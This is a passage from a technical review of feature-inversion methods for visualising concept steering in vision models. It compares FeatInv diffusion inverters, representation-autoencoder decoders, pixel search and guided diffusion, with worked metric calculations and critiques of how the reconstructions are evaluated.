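A baseline in the manuscript's appendix makes the class agreement less impressive. Neukirch and colleagues gave MiniSD no feature map, only a prompt that named the class and a broader category, such as a tench, which is a kind of cyprinid. ResNet50 assigned the named class to 68 percent of the resulting images, ConvNeXt to 71 percent and SwinV2 to 72 percent. For ResNet50, the prompt alone did better than the feature map's 63 percent, although the feature-map test compares against the classifier's own answer for a photograph rather than a given name. A generic picture of the right species can pass this test, so the agreement rate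 can't show that an inverter has recovered an animal's pose, its colours or the background. The evidence for those comes from the similarity and from looking at the pictures.

### What FID measures

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images as groups. It runs both sets through Inception, an older image classifier, and summarises each set's activations by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. The distance is

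FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. It is zero when both sets have the same means and covariances.

The images that MiniSD made from class names had an FID of around 29, while those made from full feature maps had an FID between 7 and 12. Part of this improvement is expected because the inverter works from feature maps of the same photographs that FID uses for comparison, so the reconstructions have the same mix of close-ups, landscapes and cluttered backgrounds.

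FID doesn't measure whether each reconstruction matches its own photograph. If someone shuffled all 10,000 reconstructions, so that the toucan's was paired with the traffic light's photograph, the FID would stay the same.

FID can also miss errors that don't show up in Inception's activations. Rousselot and colleagues generated images to match the Inception activations of photographs, and measured an FID of 3.81 with the same copy of Inception. With a differently trained copy, the same images scored 33.52, worse than the 26.21 for ordinary images from the same generator. When they matched the activations of DINOv2 instead, the two copies gave nearly the same FID. The problem is therefore probably small for FeatInv, which doesn't train on Inception's activations.

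### Averaged features and the earlier diffusion inverter

Researchers had used a diffusion model to turn activations into images before FeatInv. According to Rousselot and colleagues, earlier researchers had used normalizing flows, a type of invertible network, to sample images that share the same activations, and Bordes and colleagues got better pictures by switching to a diffusion model. Their inverter works from one vector for the whole image, with no grid. Neukirch and colleagues regard it as the closest earlier work, but consider a single vector too coarse for many purposes.

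The lower half of the table reports a test of this, in which FeatInv receives only the average of each feature map. The pictures often show roughly the right subject, such as a space shuttle, but lose the layout. This matters for steering because concepts such as "bird's head" belong to a part of the image. If φ and φ′ both lose their layout before they reach the inverter, the two pictures can't reliably show where the change happened.

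The low class agreement is harder to explain. ResNet50's head computes its scores from exactly this average, so the average contains all the information that determines the top class. Yet the reconstruction kept the top class only 22 percent of the time, so the inverter evidently didn't use some of that information. The experiment shows that this design works poorly with averaged input, but other designs might do better. It also doesn't test the inverter that Bordes and colleagues built, because they trained a diffusion model for the purpose instead of attaching a ControlNet to a frozen text-to-image model.

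### The guidance scale

At each denoising step, MiniSD predicts the noise twice, with the text prompt and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_without + s(ε_with − ε_without).

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the result is the prediction with the prompt, and larger values push the image further towards the prompt. Neukirch and colleagues chose the scale that gave the lowest FID, which was 1.75 for full feature maps and 8 for averages.

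In their ConvNeXt tests, raising the guidance scale with full maps made colours more saturated and distorted the shapes of objects. With averages, it made objects look better, and the pictures looked unnatural without strong guidance. The two kinds of reconstruction therefore rely on the prompt to very different degrees. At a scale of 8, much of the picture's realism comes from MiniSD's response to the prompt, and a viewer could easily mistake it for information in the activations.

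A high scale could also hide the effect of steering, because it pushes both reconstructions towards the same kind of picture. A low scale is safer for a before-and-after comparison, and it has to be the same for both images.

### Testing the reconstructions on other networks

An inverter might produce patterns that only its own classifier recognises. Feather and colleagues produced images that matched a network's activations but looked like noise to people. To check for this, Neukirch and colleagues ran each set of reconstructions through all three networks. The table shows how often a network gave the photograph and its reconstruction the same top class, with the top-five figure in brackets.

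| Activations from | Classified by ResNet50 | Classified by ConvNeXt | Classified by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% (87%) | 60% (85%) | 65% (87%) |
| ConvNeXt | 72% (92%) | 76% (94%) | 80% (95%) |
| SwinV2 | 77% (94%) | 79% (95%) | 81% (95%) |

The numbers depend mostly on which network supplied the activations, and much less on which one classifies the result. ResNet50 does better on reconstructions from SwinV2 (77 percent) than on those from its own activations (63 percent). The diagonal doesn't stand out, as it would if the inverters were producing patterns that only one network responds to. The reconstructions seem to contain ordinary visual content that any of these classifiers can use.

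However, all three networks learned to classify the same ImageNet classes, so they may share blind spots. The test also has the same weakness as before, since a generic picture of the right class would transfer between networks too. Because the test covers only finished images, it gives little support to the hope that an inverter trained for one network will need only light fine-tuning to work with another, although Neukirch and colleagues cite the results as evidence for this.

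The May 2025 manuscript also includes a small test on artworks, whose style differs from that of ImageNet photographs. The reconstructions from ConvNeXt kept the subject well but changed the style more than they did for photographs. The inverter may therefore replace an unusual style with a more photographic one, which would be a problem when steering a concept such as "brushstrokes". The manuscript shows examples of the style change but does not measure it, and covers only the last feature map of each network. Neukirch and colleagues later published an extended version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

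### What a similarity of 0.6 supports

Neukirch and colleagues conclude from their tests that the reconstructions closely match the original activations. This seems fair for how the ConvNeXt and SwinV2 pictures look, but it is too strong for the activations themselves. The median cosine similarity across positions is roughly 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. At that angle, a reconstructed vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 along the original vector and a component of length 0.8 perpendicular to it.

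It is still far above chance. The reconstructions from averages give a rough floor of 0.09 to 0.18, since they often show the right subject in the wrong arrangement. So when an unedited ConvNeXt reconstruction shows a bird on the left and leaves on the right, it is reasonable to think that the feature map contained both, in those places. The exact shade of the tail and the number of leaves are less certain, because MiniSD could have filled them in.

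Rousselot and colleagues compare their generated images with two references, the photograph's nearest neighbour in the dataset and a slightly altered copy of the photograph. FeatInv reports neither, though both take little compute and would make its results easier to judge. If a reconstruction's activations are no closer to the target than the nearest neighbour's, the researcher could just look at the neighbour instead. The altered copy would be especially useful, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change the vector at every position while the picture looks the same to a person. Some of the gap between 0.6 and 1 may come from such harmless shifts, and some from resizing, since MiniSD's images have to be enlarged from 256 × 256 to 384 × 384 pixels before SwinV2 can process them.

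The error is also large compared with a typical edit. Suppose a concept accounts for a fifth of an activation vector's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest. Shrinking the concept to a quarter of its size moves the vector by 0.34 times its length, and the steered vector still has a similarity of 0.94 with the original. A reconstruction with a similarity of 0.6 and the same length as the original differs from it by 0.89 times that length, more than two and a half times the size of the edit. Comparing the edited and unedited reconstructions therefore depends heavily on both having the same errors. The reconstruction test can't show how much error they share, because both the test and the training used only activations from real photographs.

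## Using a direct decoder or a search instead

FeatInv's image depends partly on the random noise it starts from. A direct decoder computes an image from the activations in one pass, without random noise. A search like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, which adjusts an image until its activations are close to the target, doesn't need a trained inverter. Either can serve as D when comparing D(φ) with D(φ′), but their errors differ from a diffusion model's.

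### Training a decoder on a frozen encoder

The decoder in Gu and colleagues' method comes from research on image generation. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace the autoencoders that diffusion models usually rely on. Their representation autoencoder (RAE) keeps an existing vision encoder frozen and trains only a decoder, a vision transformer that turns patch tokens back into pixels.

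For each training photograph x, the encoder computes φ = f(x) and the decoder produces x̂ = D(φ). Training minimises

L1(x̂, x) + w₁ LPIPS(x̂, x) + w₂ GAN(x̂, x),

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. L1 is the average absolute difference between pixels. LPIPS runs both images through another pretrained network and compares the activations, which tracks visible differences in texture and structure better than pixels do. For the GAN term, a further network learns to tell reconstructions from photographs, and the decoder's loss falls when that network gets it wrong.

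Zheng and colleagues measured the result with rFID, the FID between ImageNet's validation photographs and their reconstructions. They also trained a linear classifier on each encoder's activations.

| Encoder | rFID | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP 2-B | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| Stable Diffusion's autoencoder | 0.62 | about 8% |

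MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of photographs, so it makes sense that its activations are the easiest to turn back into pixels. But those activations are less useful than DINOv2's for recognising objects, so the easiest encoder to invert may not be the one whose concepts researchers most want to study.

These scores are far below FeatInv's 7 to 12, although the two tests use different encoders and numbers of images. The amount of input explains part of the gap. DINOv2-B turns an image into 256 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 in total, as many as a 256 × 256 colour image contains. ResNet50's last feature map has about half as many, on a much coarser grid.

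An RAE decoder learns from tokens of real photographs. Zheng and colleagues expected it to work poorly on the slightly different tokens that a diffusion model generates, so they added noise to the tokens during decoder training. Steered tokens also differ from those of real photographs, so this kind of training could make a decoder more stable under steering. It could also hide small edits, because the decoder learns to produce the same photograph even when its tokens change slightly.

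### Adding earlier layers

The last layer of an encoder has lost some detail that earlier layers still contain. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, recover it by giving the decoder the sum of the last K layers' tokens:

φ = z_(L−K+1) + … + z_L,

where z_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ and L is the number of layers. The encoder stays frozen, and the sum has the same size as a single layer's output. This is RAEv2, the version that Gu and colleagues use.

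With DINOv3-L, which has 24 layers, going from K = 1 to K = 23 lowered the rFID from 0.60 to 0.18. It also raised the PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 18.93 to 27.03. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error),

so the typical pixel error fell from about 11 percent of the brightness range to about 4.5 percent. A linear classifier did almost equally well on both versions, with 85.39 and 85.24 percent accuracy.

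For steering, a large K has a drawback that these scores don't measure. If a researcher edits the tokens that enter the last block, as Gu and colleagues do, the edit can change at most two of the 23 terms in the sum, and the other 21 still represent the original bird. The unedited reconstruction would be sharper than with a small K, but the steered one might barely differ from it, or might show a mixture of the old tail and the new one. A small K avoids this but makes the unedited reconstruction blurrier or less accurate. The researcher could instead make a matching edit in every layer that enters the sum, which would require a direction for the concept in each layer.

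### Why RecSAEI uses a direct decoder

Gu and colleagues give two reasons for not using a diffusion model. Connecting a classifier's concepts to a generator often requires separate training for each type of activation, and the repeated denoising adds uncertainty about whether the image accurately shows the edited feature. A direct decoder always gives the same image for the same activations, so any difference between the original image D(φ) and the edited image D(φ′) must come from the edit.

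Neukirch and colleagues start both images from the same noise, which reduces the direct decoder's advantage. If that noise is fixed, their diffusion model also produces the same pair each time. But different noise would give a different pair, and a researcher who looks at only one pair can't tell which differences between the two images would appear in every pair. A direct decoder needs no starting noise. It can still invent details, though, and repeating the reconstruction won't expose them because they will be the same every time.

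The RAE decoder reads only patch tokens, so its image of a steered [CLS] feature actually shows Gu and colleagues' combined patch edit. A different patch edit might raise the feature just as much.

### Why some decoders blur

A decoder's loss determines what it does when the activations leave something open. Suppose that, among all photographs compatible with certain activations, 60 percent show a white tail (brightness 1) and 40 percent a black one (brightness 0). If the decoder outputs brightness c, its expected squared error is

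0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c²,

which is smallest at c = 0.6, the average. A decoder trained on squared error therefore paints a light grey tail that appears in none of the photographs. The L1 loss is smallest at the median, which here is white, and a GAN term penalises grey tails because they look unlike real ones.

This affects how to read a series of images at increasing steering strength. If an edit raises the share of white tails from 30 to 60 percent, a decoder trained with squared error shows the tail brightening smoothly from dark to light grey. A decoder trained with L1 alone shows the tail switching from black to white. Neither series shows directly that the evidence for a white tail became stronger while the answer stayed uncertain.

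In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of blur reflects missing information. They trained inverse networks on squared error while also fine-tuning the vision model to keep the information needed for reconstruction. The more weight they gave to keeping this information, the sharper the images became and the worse the model did at its original task. So at least part of the blur comes from detail that the model normally discards.

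A sharper picture isn't necessarily more accurate, though. Their end-to-end decoder for a vision transformer had a PSNR of 22.2 and an FID of 34.8. Singh and colleagues' decoder for DINOv3's last layer had a lower PSNR, 18.93, but a far better rFID, 0.60. The encoders differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results fit what we'd expect from the decoders' losses. The squared-error decoder gets closer to the original pixels on average, while the other decoder's pictures look like photographs.

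### Inverting a network in steps

Rathjens and colleagues mainly propose inverting a network one stage at a time. Each inverse module learns to recover the previous stage's activations, and chaining the modules reconstructs the image. If a network with p parameters has n equally large stages, training a separate decoder from each stage to the image takes about (n + 1)p/2 parameters in total, while the chain takes p. For DETR, an object detector with a ResNet-50 followed by a transformer, the chain reduced the total from 358 million to 96 million parameters.

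The chain produces less accurate pixels, but for some networks its pictures are easier to recognise. On the last stage of Swin, a transformer, the classifier correctly identified 46 percent of the chain's reconstructions and 17 percent of the end-to-end decoder's, even though the chain's squared error was over 60 percent higher. Rathjens and colleagues explain that an end-to-end decoder can fill gaps with grey averages, while a chain has to produce plausible content at intermediate stages. For the standard vision transformer (ViT), the classifier identified 60 percent correctly with either approach.

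Direct decoders can take a lot of compute to train. Rathjens and colleagues trained most modules for about 100 passes over the data, and one pass for ViT took 377 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 processor. At that rate, 100 passes would take roughly 630 hours, several times the compute for one FeatInv model. The researchers did little to optimise training, and a less ambitious decoder can need much less compute.

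### Changing colours and tokens

To see what happens to unusual inputs, Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects in photographs and used their inverse networks to reconstruct the images from several stages of each model. In DETR, the new colours remained in reconstructions from the ResNet but faded in those from the transformer. A green stop sign became red again, and a greyscale giraffe became yellow. In ViT, the changed colours remained visible throughout.

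The inverse modules might have added the red themselves, since most stop signs in their training data are red. Rathjens and colleagues checked the interpretation without reconstruction by running the original models on recoloured images. ViT's accuracy fell and DETR's did not, as one would expect if DETR discards much of the colour. This is a good approach for steering research because it uses the pictures to form a hypothesis and then tests it against the network's behaviour.

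Other details are harder to attribute. When a photograph showed a man in a tie, the reconstruction from DETR's later stages also gave him a suit. Rathjens and colleagues interpret such additions as associations that DETR has learned. But the inverse modules trained on the same kind of photographs and could have learned them too. In one version, the inverse module received only boxes and the most likely class for each, but the reconstruction still showed coloured, textured objects, so the colours and textures must have come from the inverse module.

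They also replaced 20 percent of the tokens with noise. With DETR, the standard inverse network filled the gaps with plausible content, so a viewer couldn't tell which tokens had changed. The changed regions became visible when they used an inverse network that reconstructs each region from its own token alone. With ViT, the noise was clearly visible in the affected patches, even though its inverse network can combine tokens.

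A decoder can therefore hide an edit when neighbouring tokens contain enough information to undo it. This could happen under Gu and colleagues' rule of editing only the most active patches. If the steered reconstruction hardly changes, steering more patches could show whether the decoder has been filling in from the unedited ones.

### Edits with a known answer

For most concepts, nobody knows what the correct steered image looks like. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) chose an edit whose correct result they could produce, swapping the red and blue channels of a photograph. Their decoder has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the result, and they trained it with squared error on 115,000 photographs.

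They computed SigLIP 2's activations for 1,024 photographs before and after the swap, and fitted a matrix Q that maps each original token to its swapped counterpart. They required Q to preserve lengths and to undo itself when applied twice, as the colour swap does. On new photographs, they then compared two images:

D(Qφ) and D(f(x_swapped)).

The first shows the edit made inside the encoder, and the second shows what the encoder computes when the colours in the photograph are actually swapped. The two looked nearly identical.

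This edit is closely related to the ones that steer a concept. A matrix that preserves lengths and undoes itself always has the form Q = I − 2P, where P picks out the part of a vector in some subspace. So

φ′ = Qφ = φ − 2Pφ,

which reverses the part of φ in a colour subspace and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. Neukirch and colleagues' edit subtracts 0.75 times the concept part instead of twice that part, though their subspaces needn't be perpendicular to the rest.

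Allakhverdov and colleagues also fitted a linear map that slightly dims the blue channel. Applying it repeatedly, up to twelve times, removed more and more blue, as intended. A third map turned the activations of greyscale photographs into those of coloured ones. It worked well for grass, sky and skin, whose colours are easy to guess, but it couldn't recover colours that couldn't be guessed from the greyscale photograph.

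*Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, presented at the WACV conference in 2026, reports the same kinds of edits and also checks them with vision-language models. The swaps changed the colours these models recognised in the reconstructions, so the finding depends less on a few examples judged by eye.

These are some of the best results for steering with a direct decoder, but they come from a favourable case. A photograph with swapped colours is still an image, so the encoder can produce the target activations. Weakening "white tail" may produce activations that no image would give. Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that their decoder may give implausible results for activations its training data covers poorly. They trained it without reference to the edits, so it couldn't learn to make those edits look good, but this doesn't improve the coverage of its training data.

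Their decoder also scales every token to length 1 before using it, so lengthening a token doesn't change the image. As α grows, adding αv to a token brings the scaled token closer to the direction of v, so the image eventually stops changing.

Researchers had previously edited a classifier's output and inverted the result. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) describes a generator that turns logits, the class scores before their conversion into probabilities, into images of 64 × 64 pixels. It is a modified BigGAN, a generator that normally takes a class label. The researchers studied three ImageNet classifiers, one of them trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, and edited the logits to see how the images changed. Editing logits shows what information about an image the scores still contain, but it cannot isolate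 a concept inside the network because logits are the network's output.

### Searching for an image

A search can show a steered concept by minimizing Mahendran and Vedaldi's objective, including the penalty R on unnatural images, with φ′ as the target. The program starts from noise or an existing image, computes how each pixel affects the objective, changes all the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeats. The search needs no training and works on activations from any layer through which it can compute gradients, including those of the [CLS] token. It also gives the remaining distance to φ′, which measures how closely the final image's activations match the edited ones.

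A search without a strong prior on natural images tends to match the target activations through changes that mean nothing to a person. Rousselot and colleagues showed this with coloured digits. When they adjusted pixels directly, the activations moved closer to the target through changes to individual pixels, much like those an adversarial attack uses to alter a classifier's output. When they searched among the latents of an autoencoder, the digits kept their shape and the colours changed smoothly.

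Onoo and colleagues used a milder remedy, Deep Image Prior, in which an untrained convolutional network outputs the image and the search adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. This kind of network produces smooth shapes more easily than pixel noise, so it suppresses some artefacts without being trained on any photographs.

Their recovery of original images from heavily disturbed activations shows another weakness of searching. Near the original photograph, a small pixel change Δ changes the activations by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives. If δ is the edit, the search without R approximately minimises

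‖JΔ − δ‖².

The search can match only the part of the activation change δ that some pixel change Δ could produce. If δ has no such part, the best choice is Δ = 0, and the search returns the original image.

One of the layers they tested, VGG19's conv3_1, has 802,816 activations for an image of 150,528 numbers. Near any photograph, pixel changes can therefore move the activations along at most 19 percent of their independent directions. On average, they can't reproduce at least 81 percent of random noise in the activations, measured by squared length. This helps explain why the original image came back almost intact. Onoo and colleagues found the same pattern in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, but only in the lower layers of CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images.

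Changing an image can probably reproduce more of a concept direction built from real photographs than of random noise. Still, if a search leaves the image unchanged, there may be no nearby image with the edited activations. The remaining distance between the image's activations and the edited ones helps to recognise this case. A decoder would return a picture without this warning.

### Guiding an existing diffusion model

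Rousselot and colleagues combine a search with the knowledge of a pretrained diffusion model. They don't train anything for the classifier they study. At each denoising step, the program estimates what the finished picture would look like from the current noisy image x_t:

x̂₀ = x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p(x_t).

Here σ_t is the noise level. The diffusion model supplies the gradient, which points towards more probable images. The program runs x̂₀ through the classifier and measures the squared distance between the classifier's activations and the target. It then searches for a correction to x_t that reduces this distance, penalizing large corrections and departures from the diffusion model's usual denoising. It adds the correction and takes the next denoising step.

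Early estimates are blurry, but the target activations may depend on fine detail. On ImageNet, this mismatch sometimes produced oversaturated images with too much texture. Rousselot and colleagues fixed this by adding the same amount of noise to the original photograph, estimating a clean picture from the result, and using that estimate's activations as the target for the step.

The fix needs an original photograph, and steered activations don't have one. A researcher could apply the concept edit to the activations of the blurry estimate at every step, but a direction computed from sharp photographs may not represent the same concept in a blurry image. Rousselot and colleagues studied images with unchanged activations, so this adaptation would need a separate test.

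For DINOv2, the guided images came closer to the target activations than the nearest photograph in the dataset did. They kept the main object's position and orientation, and their FID of 28.34 was only slightly worse than the unguided model's 26.21. ConvNeXt placed the correct class among its top five for 81 percent of them, compared with 96 percent for real photographs. When the target activations came from Inception instead, the share fell to 51 percent. Rousselot and colleagues see nothing concerning in the Inception images, but the drop suggests that matching one network's activations can leave out or alter much of what another network uses.

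On the coloured digits, where the full set of correct answers was known, guidance matched the target activations much better than trained generators. Trained diffusion models were better at producing the possible colours in the right proportions. Guidance is therefore better for checking whether a realistic image with the target activations exists, while a trained diffusion model is better for seeing what such images typically look like.

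The diffusion model's biases can also affect the generated image. Rousselot and colleagues started from a chest X-ray of a patient whose heart lies on the right, and guided a generator with the vision encoder of Qwen-2B. The selected samples showed the heart on the left. They conclude that the encoder retains little or nothing about the heart's position. This is plausible, but a generator trained mostly on typical anatomy would also favour the left side whenever the samples only loosely match the target activations. Comparing the encoder's activations for the X-ray and its mirror image would be a simple further check.

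### Choosing an inverter

For DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, a pretrained RAE decoder is the easiest place to start because it is fast and adds no sampling noise. For a classifier without a decoder, guidance is better for a few images because it requires no training, but training an inverter is worthwhile for thousands. A search is the most direct option for the [CLS] token.

Using two inverters with different weaknesses is more informative than running one of them twice. If the tail turns white with both a direct decoder and a guided diffusion model, the whitening is less likely to be an artefact of either, although the two could share an error because they may have learned from similar photographs. Round-trip results for a search also need careful interpretation, because the search minimises the same distance between activations that the test measures.

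| | Trained diffusion inverter | Direct decoder | Pixel search | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Two to three days on two processors per layer for FeatInv | None if a decoder exists; otherwise from modest to hundreds of processor-hours | None, but a new search for every image | None if a suitable diffusion model exists, but slow for every image |
| Sampling noise | Yes; use the same starting noise for both images | None | Only from the starting point | Yes; use the same starting noise for both images |
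| Blur or artefacts | Sharp, with invented details | Blurry with squared error; sharp with invented details when training includes a GAN loss | Meaningless pixel patterns | Sometimes too much colour and texture |
| Layers it can read | The layer it trained on | The layer or sum of layers it trained on; patch tokens only for RAE | Any layer with gradients, including [CLS] | Any layer with gradients, including [CLS] |
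| Influence of learned image statistics | Strong | Moderate to strong, depending on the loss | Weak, unless the search uses a trained generator | Strong |

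## Producing and reading the before-and-after images

FeatInv makes a before-and-after pair in less than ten seconds, but it takes longer to work out which differences come from the edit and which come from the diffusion model. To separate them, Neukirch and colleagues use a procedure called FeatInv-Viz, which makes several pairs and combines them into one map of where the picture changed.

### The FeatInv-Viz procedure

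The procedure starts from the feature map φ of one photograph, which MCD has already split into concept parts.

1. Shrink the part that belongs to the chosen concept to 25 percent at every position, which gives φ′. Keeping a quarter of it leaves φ′ closer to real activations than removing it completely would.
2. Pick a random seed, which fixes the diffusion model's starting noise, and use it to invert both φ and φ′, so that a difference in noise can't pass for an effect of the edit.
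3. At each pixel, measure the distance between the two colours, Δ = √[(R − R′)² + (G − G′)² + (B − B′)²]. This also catches a change of hue that leaves the brightness the same.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are five pairs, each with its own seed, because a single pair may contain a difference that appears only with that particular noise.
5. Take the median of the five distances at each pixel, so that one or two unusual pairs can't dominate the result.
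6. Normalise the map and mask every value below 0.33. This removes faint changes scattered across the picture.

Here is the calculation for one pixel, with invented numbers and colour values from 0 to 1. The pixel is blue in the unedited reconstruction, (0.20, 0.40, 0.80), and dark violet in the steered one, (0.20, 0.10, 0.40). The distance is

√(0² + 0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50.

Suppose the other four seeds give 0.46, 0.05, 0.52 and 0.48. The median is 0.48, while the mean would be only 0.40 because the pixel hardly changed in one pair. The May 2025 manuscript doesn't give a formula for the normalisation, but the simplest choice is to divide by the largest value on the map. If the largest value is 0.80, the pixel's value becomes 0.60. This is above 0.33, so the pixel stays visible.

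The median, the normalisation and the mask can also hide real effects. The median keeps only changes that occur at the same pixel in at least three of the five pairs. For example, weakening a concept might remove a twig from every picture. If the diffusion model had drawn the twig in a different place each time, no pixel would change in more than one or two pairs, and the map would stay blank.

Normalisation removes the overall size of the change. If a second concept's map peaks at 0.08 instead of 0.80, a pixel with a median of 0.048 also ends up at 0.60. The two maps can look equally bright even though one edit changed the picture ten times as much. Printing each map's largest value before normalisation beside it would prevent this misreading.

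The mask can remove a visible change if something else in the picture changed more. A white tail that darkens by 0.15 in all three colour channels has a distance of 0.26. Dividing by 0.80 gives 0.325, which is just under the cutoff, so the map would mark the tail as unaffected.

### The indigo bunting example

Neukirch and colleagues show FeatInv-Viz maps for four photographs of the indigo bunting, a small songbird. For each photograph, they separately weakened the three ConvNeXt concepts they associate with the sky or background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves.

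The usual way to locate a concept is to measure the length of φ_c at each position of the feature map and enlarge that coarse grid to the size of the photograph. FeatInv-Viz maps are much finer, with a value for each of 256 × 256 pixels, so they can follow the outline of a wing. But much of this extra detail depends on where the diffusion model draws the outline, which may not match the photograph exactly.

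The coarse grid is still a useful check because it shows where the edit was applied. At each position, the edit has length 0.75‖φ_c‖. In another experiment, Neukirch and colleagues combined parts of two photographs' feature maps and found that each part mainly affected its own area of the reconstruction. Pixels should therefore change mostly where φ_c is large. If the head changes but φ_c is large only among the leaves, the diffusion model may have adjusted the head to fit its new surroundings.

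The four photographs show that the procedure can produce separate regions that a person can name, but little more. The manuscript presents them as examples, not as a random sample. Even in a random sample, a concept that behaved as described in only half of the class's photographs would do so in all four about 6 percent of the time. The class is also an easier test than one with cluttered backgrounds, because a small bird on a branch against the sky divides naturally into these regions.

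The concept names are also uncertain. The "head and breast" concept could represent blue feathers, a rounded shape or the front of any bird. Photographs of female indigo buntings, which are mostly brown, could help narrow this down. If weakening the concept changed a female's head as much as a male's, "blue feathers" would be a poor name for it.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which covers steering in models that answer questions about images, uses the same standard test picture, "ironing man", for all its examples. This prevents the researchers from choosing a flattering picture for each concept, but they can still choose which concepts to show, and one picture isn't enough to tell whether an effect generalises. Drawing both the concepts and the photographs at random would help with both problems.

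### Where the picture changed and what changed

A difference map shows where the picture changed but not what the change was. The pixel in the worked example went from blue to dark violet, a distance of 0.50. A change to green (0.20, 0.70, 0.40) would have given the same distance. Swapping the two images also leaves the map unchanged, so a tail that turns from white to grey produces the same map as one that turns from grey to white.

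Users of visual explanations struggle to connect pixels to objects, attributes and abstract ideas, a problem that *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) calls the "semantic-pixel gap". For example, if a map shows a bright patch on a bunting's head, the viewer has to guess whether the head lost its colour, became blurred or turned into another bird's head.

The difference map can be misleading for concepts that don't belong to any one region. In one *Decoder-as-a-Probe* example, a model's answer that a taxi was moving relied on motion blur. After the researchers removed the "blurry" direction, the model answered that the taxi had stopped. If someone inverted an edit like this in a classifier, the pixels would probably change most along edges, because sharpening has little effect on flat areas. The difference map would then look like a line drawing, and a viewer might mistake the concept for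 "outlines".

A map of where an image changes can be enough when text already explains what the feature means. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* describes a system that writes chest X-ray reports by joining text descriptions of the active SAE features. A diffusion model shows how the X-ray changes when someone edits a feature, and the location of the change indicates which part of the X-ray a sentence refers to. If the description is wrong, the map may still highlight a plausible area and make the error harder to notice.

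If a concept has no reliable description, the viewer needs to see the unedited and steered reconstructions next to the map. The map combines five pairs using a median, so any one pair may lack a change that the map shows or contain one that the median removed. Showing two or three pairs therefore helps. The "before" image is the unedited reconstruction, even where a figure labels it "original", as Gu and colleagues do.

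### Weakening and strengthening

Neukirch and colleagues found that strengthening concepts worked less well than weakening them. They suspect this is because strengthening can make the activation vectors longer than any the inverter was trained on.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a concept accounts for a fifth of a vector's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest. If its part is multiplied by m, the length of the whole vector changes by a factor of

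√(0.8 + 0.2m²).

Weakening the concept to a quarter of its strength (m = 0.25) shortens the vector by about 10 percent. An equally large step in the other direction, to m = 1.75, lengthens it by 19 percent, and m = 4 doubles it. A slightly shortened vector is probably less unusual than one twice the normal length.

The manuscript doesn't test this explanation. One test would be to strengthen a concept, scale each vector back to its original length and invert the result. If the pictures improved, length was at least part of the problem. If they didn't, the mixture of concepts may itself be unnatural. Many photographs have no branches, but perhaps none has four times the usual amount of "branch" at one position.

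Gu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with a different encoder and a direct decoder. They compared the change in a target [CLS] feature with the average change in other features. Stronger edits were more selective when they weakened the target, but when they strengthened it, selectivity was highest at strengths of up to about 0.03, and stronger edits increasingly affected other features. They attribute this loss of selectivity to activations leaving the range seen in training, which fits Neukirch and colleagues' conjecture but doesn't identify vector length as the specific cause.

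How far a concept can be strengthened also depends on the inverter. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that predicts from learned concepts and trained a module that translates the concept activations into inputs for StyleGAN2, an existing image generator. They judged by eye that the images were reliable when they multiplied a concept's activation by up to 3 or 4. Their training encouraged the generator's inputs to stay near the average, and they warn that much stronger edits push the inputs far from it. Because they trained the concepts and the translation together, this range may not apply to an inverter for a classifier that already exists.

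Weakening a concept also has a disadvantage, because something else has to fill the space. If a branch disappears, the diffusion model paints sky or leaves in its place, and a viewer could mistake these for part of the concept. Strengthening can show the concept more directly if the edit is small. It therefore helps to produce images in both directions and look for a property that decreases when the concept is weakened and increases when it is strengthened.

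### Reading a series of strengths

A researcher can extend this comparison by producing images at several strengths. For an SAE feature, these might be γ = 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, with the same seed for every image if the inverter is a diffusion model.

Gu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a feature related to pale tail feathers. The photographs that activated it most and least left several interpretations open, including the tail's pose, its prominence and whether the bird was in flight. When they increased the feature's activation, the tail became brighter and whiter, which supports a more specific interpretation than the photographs alone.

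A series of images made with increasingly strong edits shows whether the change follows the strength of the edit, which a single before-and-after pair cannot show. A tail that gets whiter at each step is better evidence than a white tail in a single image, which may be an accident of the reconstruction. The series also shows where the images start to break down. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, steering through patch features gradually turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots, while dense-gradient steering of the same [CLS] feature soon changed the lighting and appearance of the whole picture. Someone who saw only the strongest dense-gradient edit might mistake the lighting for the concept, but the series shows that the image is breaking down.

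A series of images follows only one line through the activations, but a concept may vary along more than one dimension. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun looked for multidimensional concepts in DINOv3 and found that most of the 32,000 concepts they examined appeared to have two to four dimensions.

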